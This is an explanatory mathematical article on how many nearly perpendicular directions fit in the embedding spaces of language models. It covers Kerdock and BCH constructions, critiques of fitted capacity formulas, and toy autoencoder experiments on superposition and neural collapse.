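Seven lines in three dimensions exceed Gerzon's limit of six, so the orthoplex bound requires a coherence of at least 1/√3. The three coordinate axes and the four diagonals of a cube reach this value. Each diagonal overlaps each axis by 1/√3, and the diagonals overlap one another by only 1/3. *Game of Sloanes* (2019) explains that mathematicians usually prove a packing optimal by showing that it meets a bound.

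### Kerdock sets

Combining an orthonormal basis with vectors whose coordinates are all the same size also works in much higher dimensions. Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every vector in one overlaps every vector in the other by 1/√d in absolute value. If several bases are pairwise mutually unbiased, any two different vectors from them have an absolute overlap of 0 if they are in the same basis and 1/√d if they are not.

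In four dimensions, there are three such bases. One consists of the coordinate axes. The other two contain vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/2, with an even number of minus signs in one basis and an odd number in the other:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

(−1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, 1)/2, (1, 1, 1, −1)/2

Together, they give 12 lines with a coherence of 1/2.

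There can be at most d/2 + 1 real mutually unbiased bases in d dimensions. The proof uses the matrices wwᵀ − I/d again. Matrices from different bases have inner product zero, so the bases span perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace has d − 1 dimensions, because the d matrices from a basis sum to zero and have no other linear relation. These subspaces all lie in the space of symmetric matrices with trace zero, which has (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 dimensions and can therefore contain at most d/2 + 1 of them.

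That many bases contain d²/2 + d lines. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) states that constructions reaching this number are known only when d is a power of 4. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) credits the original construction to Cameron and Seidel. *Z4-Kerdock codes, orthogonal spreads, and extremal Euclidean line-sets* (Calderbank, Cameron and colleagues, 1997) connected these lines with Kerdock codes, a family of unusually large error-correcting codes.

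To build the set, label the d coordinates with strings of bits. At d = 4,096, each string x has 12 bits. A vector depends on a quadratic form Q, which is a sum of products of two different bits, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and on a second string s. Its coordinate at x is

(−1)^(Q(x) + s·x) / √d

where s·x is the sum of the products of matching bits. Keeping Q fixed and using all d choices of s produces an orthonormal basis. In the four-dimensional example, Q = 0 gives the basis with an even number of minus signs, and Q = x₁x₂ gives the other.

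The overlap between two vectors with different forms Q and Q′ depends on Q + Q′. Each quadratic form has a symmetric matrix of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every pair of bits whose product appears in the form. If the matrix of Q + Q′ is invertible modulo 2, all but √d of the d terms in the overlap cancel, so the overlap is exactly 1/√d in absolute value. A Kerdock set is a collection of d/2 forms in which the sum of any two has an invertible matrix. These forms give d/2 bases, and the coordinate axes give one more. Since the matrices have zeros on the diagonal, they can be invertible only if the number of bits is even, so d must be a power of 4.

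In 4,096 dimensions, the construction gives 2,049 bases containing 8,392,704 lines. Excluding the axes leaves 2²³ vectors, so 23 bits can specify each one. The coherence is 1/64, and a random set of the same size would need about 261,000 dimensions to match that coherence.

The Kerdock set has more than d(d + 1)/2 lines, so by the orthoplex bound no set of the same size has a lower coherence. It is also the largest possible set at a tolerance of exactly 1/√d. The linear programming bound that reproduces the inequality of Deregowska and Lewandowska limits such a set to d(d + 2)/2 = d²/2 + d lines, which is the size of the Kerdock set.

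Counting points instead of lines hardly changes this. The lines give d² + 2d points, and Error Correction Zoo's *Kerdock spherical code* describes the family as asymptotically optimal by Levenshtein's bound for spherical codes. So a network that cuts off negative values has room for few more directions at this tolerance.

Many model widths are not powers of 4. Three or more mutually unbiased bases can exist only if d is a perfect square, because two vectors with all coordinates ±1/√d overlap by a whole number divided by d. This excludes 768 and 12,288. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* includes a proof that there are at most three bases when d is four times an odd number, so 36 dimensions allow at most three, compared with the general limit of 19.

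But a workaround is to divide the coordinates into blocks, since vectors in different blocks are perpendicular. GPT-2's 768 dimensions split into three blocks of 256, and a Kerdock set in each gives 99,072 lines with a coherence of 1/16. GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions split into three blocks of 4,096, giving about 25 million lines with a coherence of 1/64. Random sets of the same sizes would have coherences of about 0.24 and 0.07.

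### Larger sets from BCH codes

A set with more lines than a Kerdock set must have a coherence above 1/√d. Error-correcting codes again supply good sets. A codeword of d bits becomes a unit vector if we write 1/√d for each 0 and −1/√d for each 1. If two codewords differ in D positions, their vectors have inner product 1 − 2D/d, so a code gives nearly perpendicular vectors if every two codewords differ in about half their positions.

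The duals of BCH codes, which are among the standard error-correcting codes, have this property. When d is a power of 2, there is a finite field with d elements, in which addition, multiplication and division follow the usual rules. Label the coordinates with these elements. For a whole number t, choose coefficients a₁, a₃, …, a₂ₜ₋₁ from the field, and consider the polynomial

a₁x + a₃x³ + … + a₂ₜ₋₁x^(2t−1)

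The trace, a fixed linear map, turns the polynomial's value at each x into a bit, which sets the sign of the coordinate indexed by x. Each of the t coefficients has d possible values, so this gives d^t vectors.

The overlap of two vectors is the average of the signs given by the difference between their polynomials. If t is small compared with √d, a theorem of André Weil shows that these signs nearly cancel for any two different polynomials, and the overlap is at most (2t − 2)/√d in absolute value. For t = 1, all the overlaps are zero, and the vectors form one orthonormal basis.

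The table compares these sets with random ones in 4,096 dimensions. The last column gives the number of lines the covering argument guarantees at the same tolerance when it uses accurate cap areas.

| Set | Lines | Coherence at most | Coherence of a random set this large | Covering guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerdock | 8.4 million | 0.016 | 0.125 | fewer than the axes |
| BCH, t = 2 | 16.8 million | 0.031 | 0.13 | fewer than the axes |
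| BCH, t = 3 | 69 billion | 0.063 | 0.16 | 16,000 |
| BCH, t = 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.094 | 0.18 | 500 million |
| BCH, t = 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.125 | 0.20 | 10¹⁵ |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the BCH set with t = 4 has about 40,000 times as many lines as the covering argument guarantees, but still far fewer than Levenshtein's upper bound allows.

The BCH sets lose their advantage in higher dimensions. At a fixed tolerance ε, the largest usable t is about ε√d/2, so ln N grows roughly like √d ln d, while the covering argument guarantees sets for which ln N grows in proportion to d. At a tolerance of 0.1, the BCH sets are larger than the covering guarantee in 8,192 dimensions, but in 16,384 dimensions the guarantee is more than 100,000 times larger.

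## Computer searches and estimates at the widths of real models

At the widths of real models, computer searches have so far found much smaller sets of almost-orthogonal directions than algebraic constructions give. Some popular estimates of how many directions fit, including one published as an upper bound, conflict with proven results.

### Guarantees and limits at three widths

The table compares four counts at the widths of the smallest GPT-2 model, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3. The random column is the union bound, exp(dε²/4), and the pruned column is the deletion bound, exp(dε²/2)/4. The next column is the value of the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein formula at each width, treated as if it were exact. The last column is a proven upper limit on the number of lines, taken from the simple form of Levenshtein's bound except in the first row, where the inequality of Deregowska and Lewandowska gives a smaller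 limit.

| Width d | Tolerance ε | Random | Pruned | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein formula | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 56 | 550,000 |
| 768 | 0.1 | 7 | 12 | 740,000 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 768 | 0.2 | 2,200 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 13 | 42 | 2 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 28,000 | 200 million | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁰² | 10¹¹⁸ |
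| 12,288 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 1.2 million | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 12,288 | 0.1 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 8 × 10⁹³ | 2 × 10¹¹³ |
| 12,288 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁵³ | 10¹⁰⁶ | 10³⁰⁷ | 6 × 10³²⁹ |

Only the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein column is asymptotic. In the first row it gives 56 vectors, even though the 768 coordinate axes are already orthogonal. In every row it is at least several thousand times smaller than the proven limit, so at these widths it is only an estimate of the upper limit.

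The random and pruned counts are valid at every width. Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* proves the random count for vectors of random signs, limiting only positive overlaps, and describes the count as tight up to constants in the exponent. This is true at a fixed tolerance, but the constant can be large. At a tolerance of 0.1, it is a factor of about 7 in the exponent, which in 4,096 dimensions is the difference between 28,000 vectors and 2 × 10³¹.

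Explicit constructions fill part of the gap. For example, in 768 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, pruning guarantees only 12 vectors, but three Kerdock sets in separate blocks contain 99,072 lines, each of which gives one vector.

### Searches with up to 8,000 vectors

Luisto searched for sets of up to 8,000 almost-orthogonal vectors at eight widths d between 32 and 2,048. One of his three methods draws twice as many random vectors as needed and discards half of them. Another takes a random orthonormal basis of a larger space, keeps only the first d coordinates of each vector, and again discards half.

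Discarding the worst vectors one at a time may not leave the largest subset in which every pair meets the tolerance. To find that subset, we can draw a graph whose points are the vectors, join every two that meet the tolerance, and look for the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. This is the maximum clique problem, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

The third method treats each line as a pair of opposite points on the sphere and makes all the points repel one another. It starts from a random arrangement and minimizes the sum of 1/(distance)^p over all pairs of points. The larger p is, the more the closest pairs dominate the sum. Luisto's results improved as p rose to about 16 and then got worse, most likely because the computer started rounding very small numbers to zero. Loss functions that targeted only the largest overlaps did not work well.

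In 768 dimensions, his best sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 vectors had coherences of 0.032, 0.057 and 0.082. He concludes that at tolerances around 0.1, this space can hold about ten times as many directions as it has dimensions.

The repelling points ended up with overlaps clustered around two values, especially at small widths. A search that works well should produce this pattern, because the total-overlap bound means that a large set can improve on random directions only by making its overlaps more equal in size.

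The Kerdock sets show that Luisto's results are far from any mathematical limit, although he suggests that similar results from different methods could be weak evidence that a limit is near. In 256 dimensions, his best set of 600 vectors has a coherence of 0.071, while a Kerdock set has 33,024 lines and a coherence of 0.0625. Even in 64 dimensions, his 200 vectors have a coherence of 0.15, compared with 0.125 for a Kerdock set of 2,112 lines.

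### Guha's optimization

Guha ran a larger search, with up to 32,000 vectors and 13 widths from 32 to 4,096. It also started from random unit vectors, but it minimized

sum of |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩|^p over all i ≠ j

with p between 40 and 60. At such high powers, the largest overlaps account for almost all of the sum. If one overlap is 10 percent larger than another, its 50th power is 117 times as large. Each run took 5,000 steps of Adam, a standard version of gradient descent. Sets of more than 8,000 vectors were expensive to optimize, so Guha ran them only at widths of 1,536 and above.

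For comparison, Guha drew 1,000 random sets for each choice of N and d and recorded the lowest coherence among them. The results closely followed

ε² = 3.029 ln(N)/d

with an average error of 1.3 percent. The theorem of Cai and Jiang has a constant of 4 in place of 3.029, but this is a limit for typical sets, and real sets approach it slowly. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the limiting formula gives a coherence of 0.101. A typical draw actually has about 0.095, and the best of 1,000 draws has about 0.088.

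No formula of this form fitted the optimized sets. Even with the best constant, the average error was about 975 percent. Replacing ln N with ln(N/d) reduced it to 7.9 percent:

ε² = 1.293 ln(N/d)/d, or N = d · exp(dε²/1.293)

The change makes sense because d vectors can be exactly perpendicular. The coherence of an optimized set should therefore approach zero as N falls to d, as it does in the new formula. When N is only slightly larger than d, the formula gives a coherence about 14 percent above the Welch bound, so the optimizer came close to the bound. At larger N, its results were further above the bound.

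The next table compares the searches with Kerdock sets. At a width of 768, it uses the three sets in blocks of 256. The random and optimized values come from Guha's two formulas. Any N lines from a Kerdock set have at most the coherence shown.

| Width d | N | Random, best of 1,000 | Luisto's search | Guha's optimized sets | Kerdock | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8,000 | 0.326 | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.0625 | 0.061 |
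| 768 | 8,000 | 0.188 | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.0625 | 0.034 |
| 1,024 | 8,000 | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.088 | not tried | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

In 4,096 dimensions, optimization reduces the coherence of 32,000 random vectors from about 0.088 to 0.025. But a Kerdock set in the same space has 8.4 million lines with a coherence of 0.016, so any 32,000 of them would have lower coherence than the optimized vectors.

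Gradient descent presumably gets stuck in arrangements that no small movement of the vectors can improve. There is little reason to expect it to find a Kerdock set, whose structure depends on exact algebraic cancellations among thousands of coordinates.

### Why the fitted formula is not an upper bound

Guha uses the optimized sets to define a model's "representational capacity", an upper bound on the number of directions available to it. Guha calculates this bound by solving the fitted formula for N, using the model's width and a tolerance estimated from its token embeddings. But a search can only show that a set exists, and larger sets may exist that it failed to find.

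For example, in 4,096 dimensions with a tolerance of 1/64, the formula gives

N = 4,096 × exp(1/1.293) ≈ 8,900

At the same width and tolerance, a Kerdock set has 8,392,704 lines, about 950 times as many. So the formula is not an upper bound, even at a width that Guha tested.

For the capacities of individual models, Guha uses a version of the formula with four fitted constants:

ε² = 0.458 · (ln(N^1.067/d))^1.447 / d^0.972

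This version fits the optimized sets slightly better, with an average error of 5.4 percent. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and an estimated tolerance of 0.0645, it gives a capacity of about 40 million, while the simpler version gives 2.2 billion. The two formulas agree closely on the data but differ by a factor of 54 here because both estimates are extrapolated far beyond it. Even 40 million is more than 1,000 times the size of the largest set Guha optimized.

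Both numbers are too low to be upper bounds. The BCH set with t = 3 has 69 billion lines in 4,096 dimensions and a coherence of at most 0.0625, which is within the tolerance for Llama 2 7B.

The four-constant formula also fails at larger widths, where even random directions exceed the capacity it predicts. For Llama 2 70B (width 8,192), Guha estimates a tolerance of 0.0996 and calculates a capacity of 8 × 10¹⁵. The covering argument guarantees about 2 × 10¹⁷ lines at this width and tolerance, roughly 28 times as many. At a fixed tolerance, the formula must fall below the guarantee once d is large enough, because its ln N grows roughly like d^0.67, while the covering argument guarantees growth in proportion to d.

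The simpler formula has the opposite problem. Its ln N grows like 0.77dε², compared with 0.5dε² for the covering argument at small tolerances. Known upper bounds allow sets this large, but nobody has proved that they exist. Outside the range of N and d that Guha tested, the simpler formula is therefore neither a proven lower bound nor a proven upper bound.

Guha acknowledges that the absolute capacities are unreliable because they depend exponentially on the tolerance, and recommends using them only to compare models. But the comparisons also depend heavily on the formula. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the calculated capacity by about 800,000, from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2.0 × 10¹⁴, and the covering guarantee by about 9 billion.

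The simpler formula describes well how closely this optimizer can pack up to 32,000 vectors. Because the optimizer constructed actual sets of vectors, the formula gives a good estimate, within the tested range, of a lower bound on how many directions are possible.

### Is random placement nearly optimal?

If random directions were already close to the best possible, none of these differences would matter much. One argument for this starts from the largest absolute overlap that each vector has with any other, averaged over the whole set. For N random vectors in d dimensions, this average is about

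√(2 ln(N)/d)

A typical vector's largest overlap with any other vector is smaller than the coherence by a factor of about √2, because the coherence is the largest overlap among all pairs.

The average grows very slowly with N. It is about 0.16 for 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions and about 0.083 for ten trillion in 8,192 dimensions, even though the second set has 100 million times as many directions. This part of the argument is correct, and it shows how much more room a wide model has.

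The next step compares random placement with the best possible placement. Suppose that each of N vectors has a cap around it with angular radius θ, and that the areas of the caps add up to the area of the sphere. Then cos θ is approximately

√(1 − N^(−2/(d−1)))

When ln N is much smaller than d, this is close to √(2 ln(N)/d), the same expression as for random directions. If every arrangement had a largest overlap of at least cos θ, random placement would be nearly optimal.

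But the calculation does not prove this. If two vectors are an angle θ apart, each lies on the edge of the other's cap, so the two caps overlap heavily. The total area of all the caps can therefore be much larger than the sphere's area, and comparing the two gives no upper limit on N. The calculation repeats the covering argument, which guarantees that sets with about this coherence exist but does not exclude better ones.

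Areas give an upper limit only if the caps do not overlap, so their radius can be at most θ/2. Luisto did this calculation for lines. In 768 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, it limits N to about 10¹³⁴, compared with 2 × 10¹² from Levenshtein's bound. Even at a tolerance of zero, it allows about 10¹¹⁷ lines, although at most 768 can be mutually perpendicular. The limit is far too high because non-overlapping caps leave most of a high-dimensional sphere empty.

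A structured set can do much better than a random one. In 8,192 dimensions, the BCH set with t = 4 has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ lines, and no two overlap by more than 0.066. Its worst overlap is smaller than the average worst overlap of ten trillion random vectors, even though the BCH set is about 450 times as large.

The claim is closer to the truth when the tolerance is fixed and d is very large. In that case, no known construction has a better exponent than the covering argument, and pruned random sets match it. Better sets might still exist, since at a tolerance of 0.1 the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound does not rule out sets of the same size with about half the coherence.

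In 4,096 dimensions, this range begins only at very large N. The BCH sets are better than the covering guarantee up to t = 5, and the guarantee becomes better at t = 6, where the BCH set has 5 × 10²¹ lines. For sets of millions or billions of directions at this width, careful placement makes a large difference.

### Billions of concepts in 12,288 dimensions

Another estimate comes from the blog post *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, which lawrenceyan shared on the forum Hacker News in September 2025. The post grew out of a correspondence with Grant Sanderson about his demonstration with 10,000 vectors. It uses a relation of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss type,

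ε² = C ln(N)/d

and settles on C = 0.2 for very large spaces. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called cgadski objected that the post extrapolates from a tiny case to 10²⁰⁰ vectors at about the width of GPT-3.

With C = 0.2, the relation gives a tolerance of 0.087 (an angle of 85 degrees) for 10²⁰⁰ vectors in 12,288 dimensions. No such set can exist, because Levenshtein's bound allows at most 2 × 10¹¹³ lines even at the looser tolerance of 0.1, and counting points instead of lines only doubles that limit. At a tolerance of 0.1 in high dimensions, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein formula requires C to be at least 0.57.

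The value of 0.2 seems to come from a graph with unclear labels. According to cgadski, the only point on the graph with C = 0.2 is either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. The first reading fits the number, because the closest of 30,000 vectors in a plane almost coincide, which makes the coherence practically 1 and C equal to 2/ln(30,000), or 0.19. C is small here only because an overlap cannot exceed 1, so the value gives no information about nearly perpendicular vectors.

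The "billions" in the post's title are still realistic. If we split GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions into three blocks of 4,096 and put a BCH set with t = 3 in each, we get about 200 billion lines with a coherence of at most 0.0625. Every pair of lines is within 3.6 degrees of perpendicular.

The post also concludes that widths of 1,000 to 20,000 are more than adequate for representing human knowledge and reasoning. Another commenter, yorwba, considered this much too optimistic. Many concepts are related, and a useful representation has to preserve which pairs are more similar than others. Small errors can change that order, so a tolerance that is adequate for keeping unrelated directions apart may be too loose for related ones.

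## Controlled experiments: small networks trained from scratch

To see which directions training produces, researchers train very small networks on artificial data. They choose the features and can read every direction from the weights. If the features are independent and rarely active, the trained directions nearly form tight frames. When they are correlated, a network can do better by giving related features heavily overlapping directions.

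### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The one that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022 compresses N feature values x into d numbers, h = Wx, and then computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁, …, w_N. Each output is therefore a linear readout of one feature plus a constant (the bias), with negative results set to zero. Training can also change the lengths of these vectors, so the diagonal entries of WᵀW need not be 1.

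On each input, a feature is active with probability p and otherwise zero. Active features take random values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on features the experimenter marked as important.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second. Its expected squared error would then be the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

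Or it could store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then makes both readings exact unless both features are active. When both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected error is p²/3, which is lower than the first option's when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.01, it is about 100 times lower.

Without the ReLU, sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the error. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear decoder can then explain only half of each feature's variance. The two unexplained halves add up to the variance of one feature, which is the same error the network would have if it dropped one feature and kept the other.

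In experiments with more features, all equally important and equally rare, Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They described this structure as "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

With one feature active, the ReLU removes every false reading in the pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, but neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so some false readings remain. The network can cancel these with a negative bias and lengthen the vectors so that a feature with value 1 still reads as 1. A lone feature with value x then reads as 1.45x − 0.45, or as zero if this is negative, so the network misses any value below 0.31.

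### Feature capacity

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all j)

where the sum includes j = i. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues used the same quantity in 2022 under the name capacity. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that overlaps heavily with many others has a capacity close to 0.

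For unit vectors, the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps with the other vectors. The table gives the values for some of the learned shapes and, for comparison, a Kerdock set.

| Set | Dimensions | Vectors | Denominator | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3/9 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 | 2/5 |
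| Kerdock set | 4,096 | 8,392,704 | 1 + 2,048 | 1/2,049 |

In every row, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. They can never add up to more. To prove this, let F be the sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, and suppose that the vectors span the whole space. The denominator of Cᵢ is then wᵢᵀFwᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

So Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Adding these limits over all i gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d.

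Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove this bound and show that if the capacities add up to exactly d, every wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame in its own subspace. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this combination a tegum product of tight frames.

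Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Features from different games therefore do not interfere with each other. The first three features have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, for a total of 3.

They also trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features and widths d from 16 to 512. The feature capacities added up to nearly d in all of them, falling slightly short when features were very rarely active. This explains why the toy model learns such regular shapes, which are all tight frames.

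At small widths, though, a total near d is weak evidence of structure, because random directions would give almost the same total. For 1,024 random unit vectors, the capacities add up to about 15.8 in 16 dimensions but only about 342 in 512. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the totals only in toy models.

The bound on total capacity doesn't limit the number of features, because each feature's share can be arbitrarily small. A total capacity of d also doesn't imply low coherence, since a tight frame can have a coherence of 1.

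### Frequent and rare features

In language, some features are much more common than others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the same kind of autoencoder on features with unequal frequencies. Their main experiments used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, with the i-th most common feature active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. At α = 0 all features are equally common, and at α = 2 a few account for most activations. A second set of networks had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Each input had one active feature on average, and active features took values between 0 and 2.

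Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Under strong weight decay, the networks kept roughly the d most common features and shrank the vectors of the others to almost zero. Under a modified rule that instead pulled every vector towards length 1, the networks gave every feature a direction.

If a network represents only d features, most of its error comes from the features it leaves out. For α above 1 and a very large number of features, the total frequency of the omitted features is proportional to 1/d^(α−1). At α = 1.2, making the network ten times wider would therefore reduce the error by a factor of only 1.6. When networks represented every feature, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, so the same increase in width would reduce it about tenfold.

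In these networks with strong superposition, the vectors fell into two groups, those longer than 1 and those shorter. The longer vectors mostly belonged to the more common features, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. About d²/2 features were strongly represented, or all N once d²/2 exceeded N. The value d²/2 is close to Gerzon's limit of d(d + 1)/2 equiangular lines.

The average squared overlap between strongly represented features was about 1/d, the same as for random directions, so the average alone is not evidence of structure. The variance is more informative because it is about 2/d² for random directions and zero for an equiangular tight frame (ETF). When the feature frequencies were fairly even, the trained sets had much less variance than random ones, and in some cases almost none.

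Liu and colleagues describe these sets as "ETF-like", but they cannot be ETFs that reach Gerzon's limit, because d + 2 is not the square of an odd number for any width in these two experiments. A Kerdock set would also have very little variance, because only about one pair in d/2 is perpendicular and all the others overlap by the same amount. Low variance does not guarantee low coherence either, since a few pairs with large overlaps would hardly affect the variance.

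### Why training might favour small overlaps

Liu and colleagues argue that training should reduce the largest overlap, μ, and not just the sum of the squared overlaps, because of how the bias works. Suppose one feature is active with value 1 and all the vectors have length 1. Every other reading is then an overlap of at most μ, so a bias of −μ cancels all the false signals, but it also lowers the correct reading by μ. If two sets of vectors have the same total squared overlap, the one with more equal overlaps needs a smaller bias and so loses less of the true signal.

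This is a plausible argument but not a proof, and Liu and colleagues say they could not solve for the best weights. When a single feature is active, the argument applies only to positive overlaps. Negative overlaps add error when two features are active together, and if inputs have one active feature on average, about a quarter of them have at least two.

The argument also helps explain why the error is proportional to 1/d. If the bias cancels all the false signals, the active feature's reading is off by about μ. For a well-spread set of up to about d²/2 vectors, μ is of order 1/√d, so the squared error is of order 1/d. Without a bias, the squared overlaps with an active feature add up to about N/d − 1, which is also roughly proportional to 1/d for fixed N much larger than d.

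In the larger networks, Liu and colleagues fitted the error as a power of 1/d under three patterns of feature frequency and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. In the smaller networks, increasing the average number of active features raised the error proportionally but did not change the exponent.

When a few features are much more common than the rest, the error falls faster than 1/d. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the d²/2 most common features cause almost no error and the remaining features cause nearly all of it. The total frequency of the remaining features is proportional to 1/d^(2(α−1)), which is close to how the measured error scales with d when α is large.

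But this cannot be the whole explanation. A further test used widths for which d²/2 was larger than N, so no features should have been left over, yet the exponent still rose somewhat above 1 for α greater than 1.5. The most common features probably get smaller overlaps than the others, with no sharp boundary between the two groups.

All these networks read each feature along the same direction they store it in. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed a version with separate directions for storing and reading. The matrix that links true values to readings still had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that averaged zero, much like the Gram matrix of a well-spread set.

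### Overlaps that help

In the experiments so far, the features were independent and overlap only caused errors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can improve the readings when features are correlated.

For example, two words that always appear together can both be stored in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The reading of the first word is x₁/2 + x₂/2, which equals x₁ because x₁ and x₂ are always the same. Both readings are exact even without a ReLU, although the two directions coincide. Each word has a capacity of 1/2, the same as in an opposite pair, so we cannot tell from capacity whether overlap is helpful or harmful.

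More generally, suppose all the inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the N-dimensional space of feature values. The network can then make WᵀW the projection onto this subspace, which leaves every input unchanged. Each feature contributes |wᵢ|²xᵢ to its own reading, and the other features together contribute the remaining (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ.

The squared lengths of the vectors in this solution add up to d, whereas those of N unit vectors add up to N, so weight decay favours this solution. The features in Liu and colleagues' experiments were independent, so the network could keep its weights small only by dropping some features. A network can also keep its weights small by letting correlated features share directions.

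Prieto and colleagues tested this on text from Wikipedia. They listed the 10,000 most common words, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which ones appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained an autoencoder with a ReLU to reproduce these records. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

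The directions for the months lay roughly on a circle, because each month tends to appear in the same texts as its neighbours. At a width of 1,000, no two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in whether each month was present. The direction for "Christmas" was close to the one for "December", so when "December" was present it strengthened the reading of "Christmas". When a text mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

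The network recovered some words almost entirely from their context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, it explained more than half the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it. A negative bias and the ReLU reduced false positives in similar passages without the word. But the network would probably fail to recover "Beatles" in a passage about an unrelated subject.

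The number of features such a network stores therefore depends on the text and on how accurately the features must be read. In one network of width 800, using a threshold of half the variance, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover and another 4,073 that required a nonlinear one. They do not have a complete theory of when a network uses correlations and when it relies on the ReLU to remove interference.

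A network can arrange its vectors regularly without storing many overlapping features. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example whether one lies north-west of another. A linear decoder could read the cities' map coordinates from their vectors, including for cities not used to fit the decoder. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the part of each vector that encoded the coordinates, and to 22 percent when they removed only that part. Treating the cities as 1,000 separate features would be misleading, because the network mainly uses two numbers for each city.

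### Classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one of c classes. Its last layer computes a score for each class, Wᵀh + b, where the columns of W are now class directions. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The class directions approach the corners of a regular simplex, so the overlap between every pair approaches −1/(c − 1).

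Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain this using a simplified model in which training can place each activation vector h anywhere. The loss is the squared error from a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If h = wᵢ(c − 1)/c for class i and every bias is 1/c, the correct class scores (c − 1)/c + 1/c = 1 and every other class scores −1/c + 1/c = 0.

A simplex with c corners needs c − 1 dimensions, so this solution exists only if c is at most d + 1. With more classes, the error cannot be zero. If we take one activation vector per class and write all the scores in a c by c table, the table has rank at most d + 1, because the product of W and the activations has rank at most d and the bias adds at most 1. Zero error would require the table to be the identity matrix, which has rank c.

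The smallest possible squared error in this case, summed over one example from each class, is c − d − 1. Many arrangements reach this minimum, including some that cannot separate all the classes. For six classes in the plane, a regular hexagon and two coinciding triangles both have the minimum error of 3. The hexagon gives each class its own direction, but the triangles place the classes in pairs that share a direction and so cannot be told apart.

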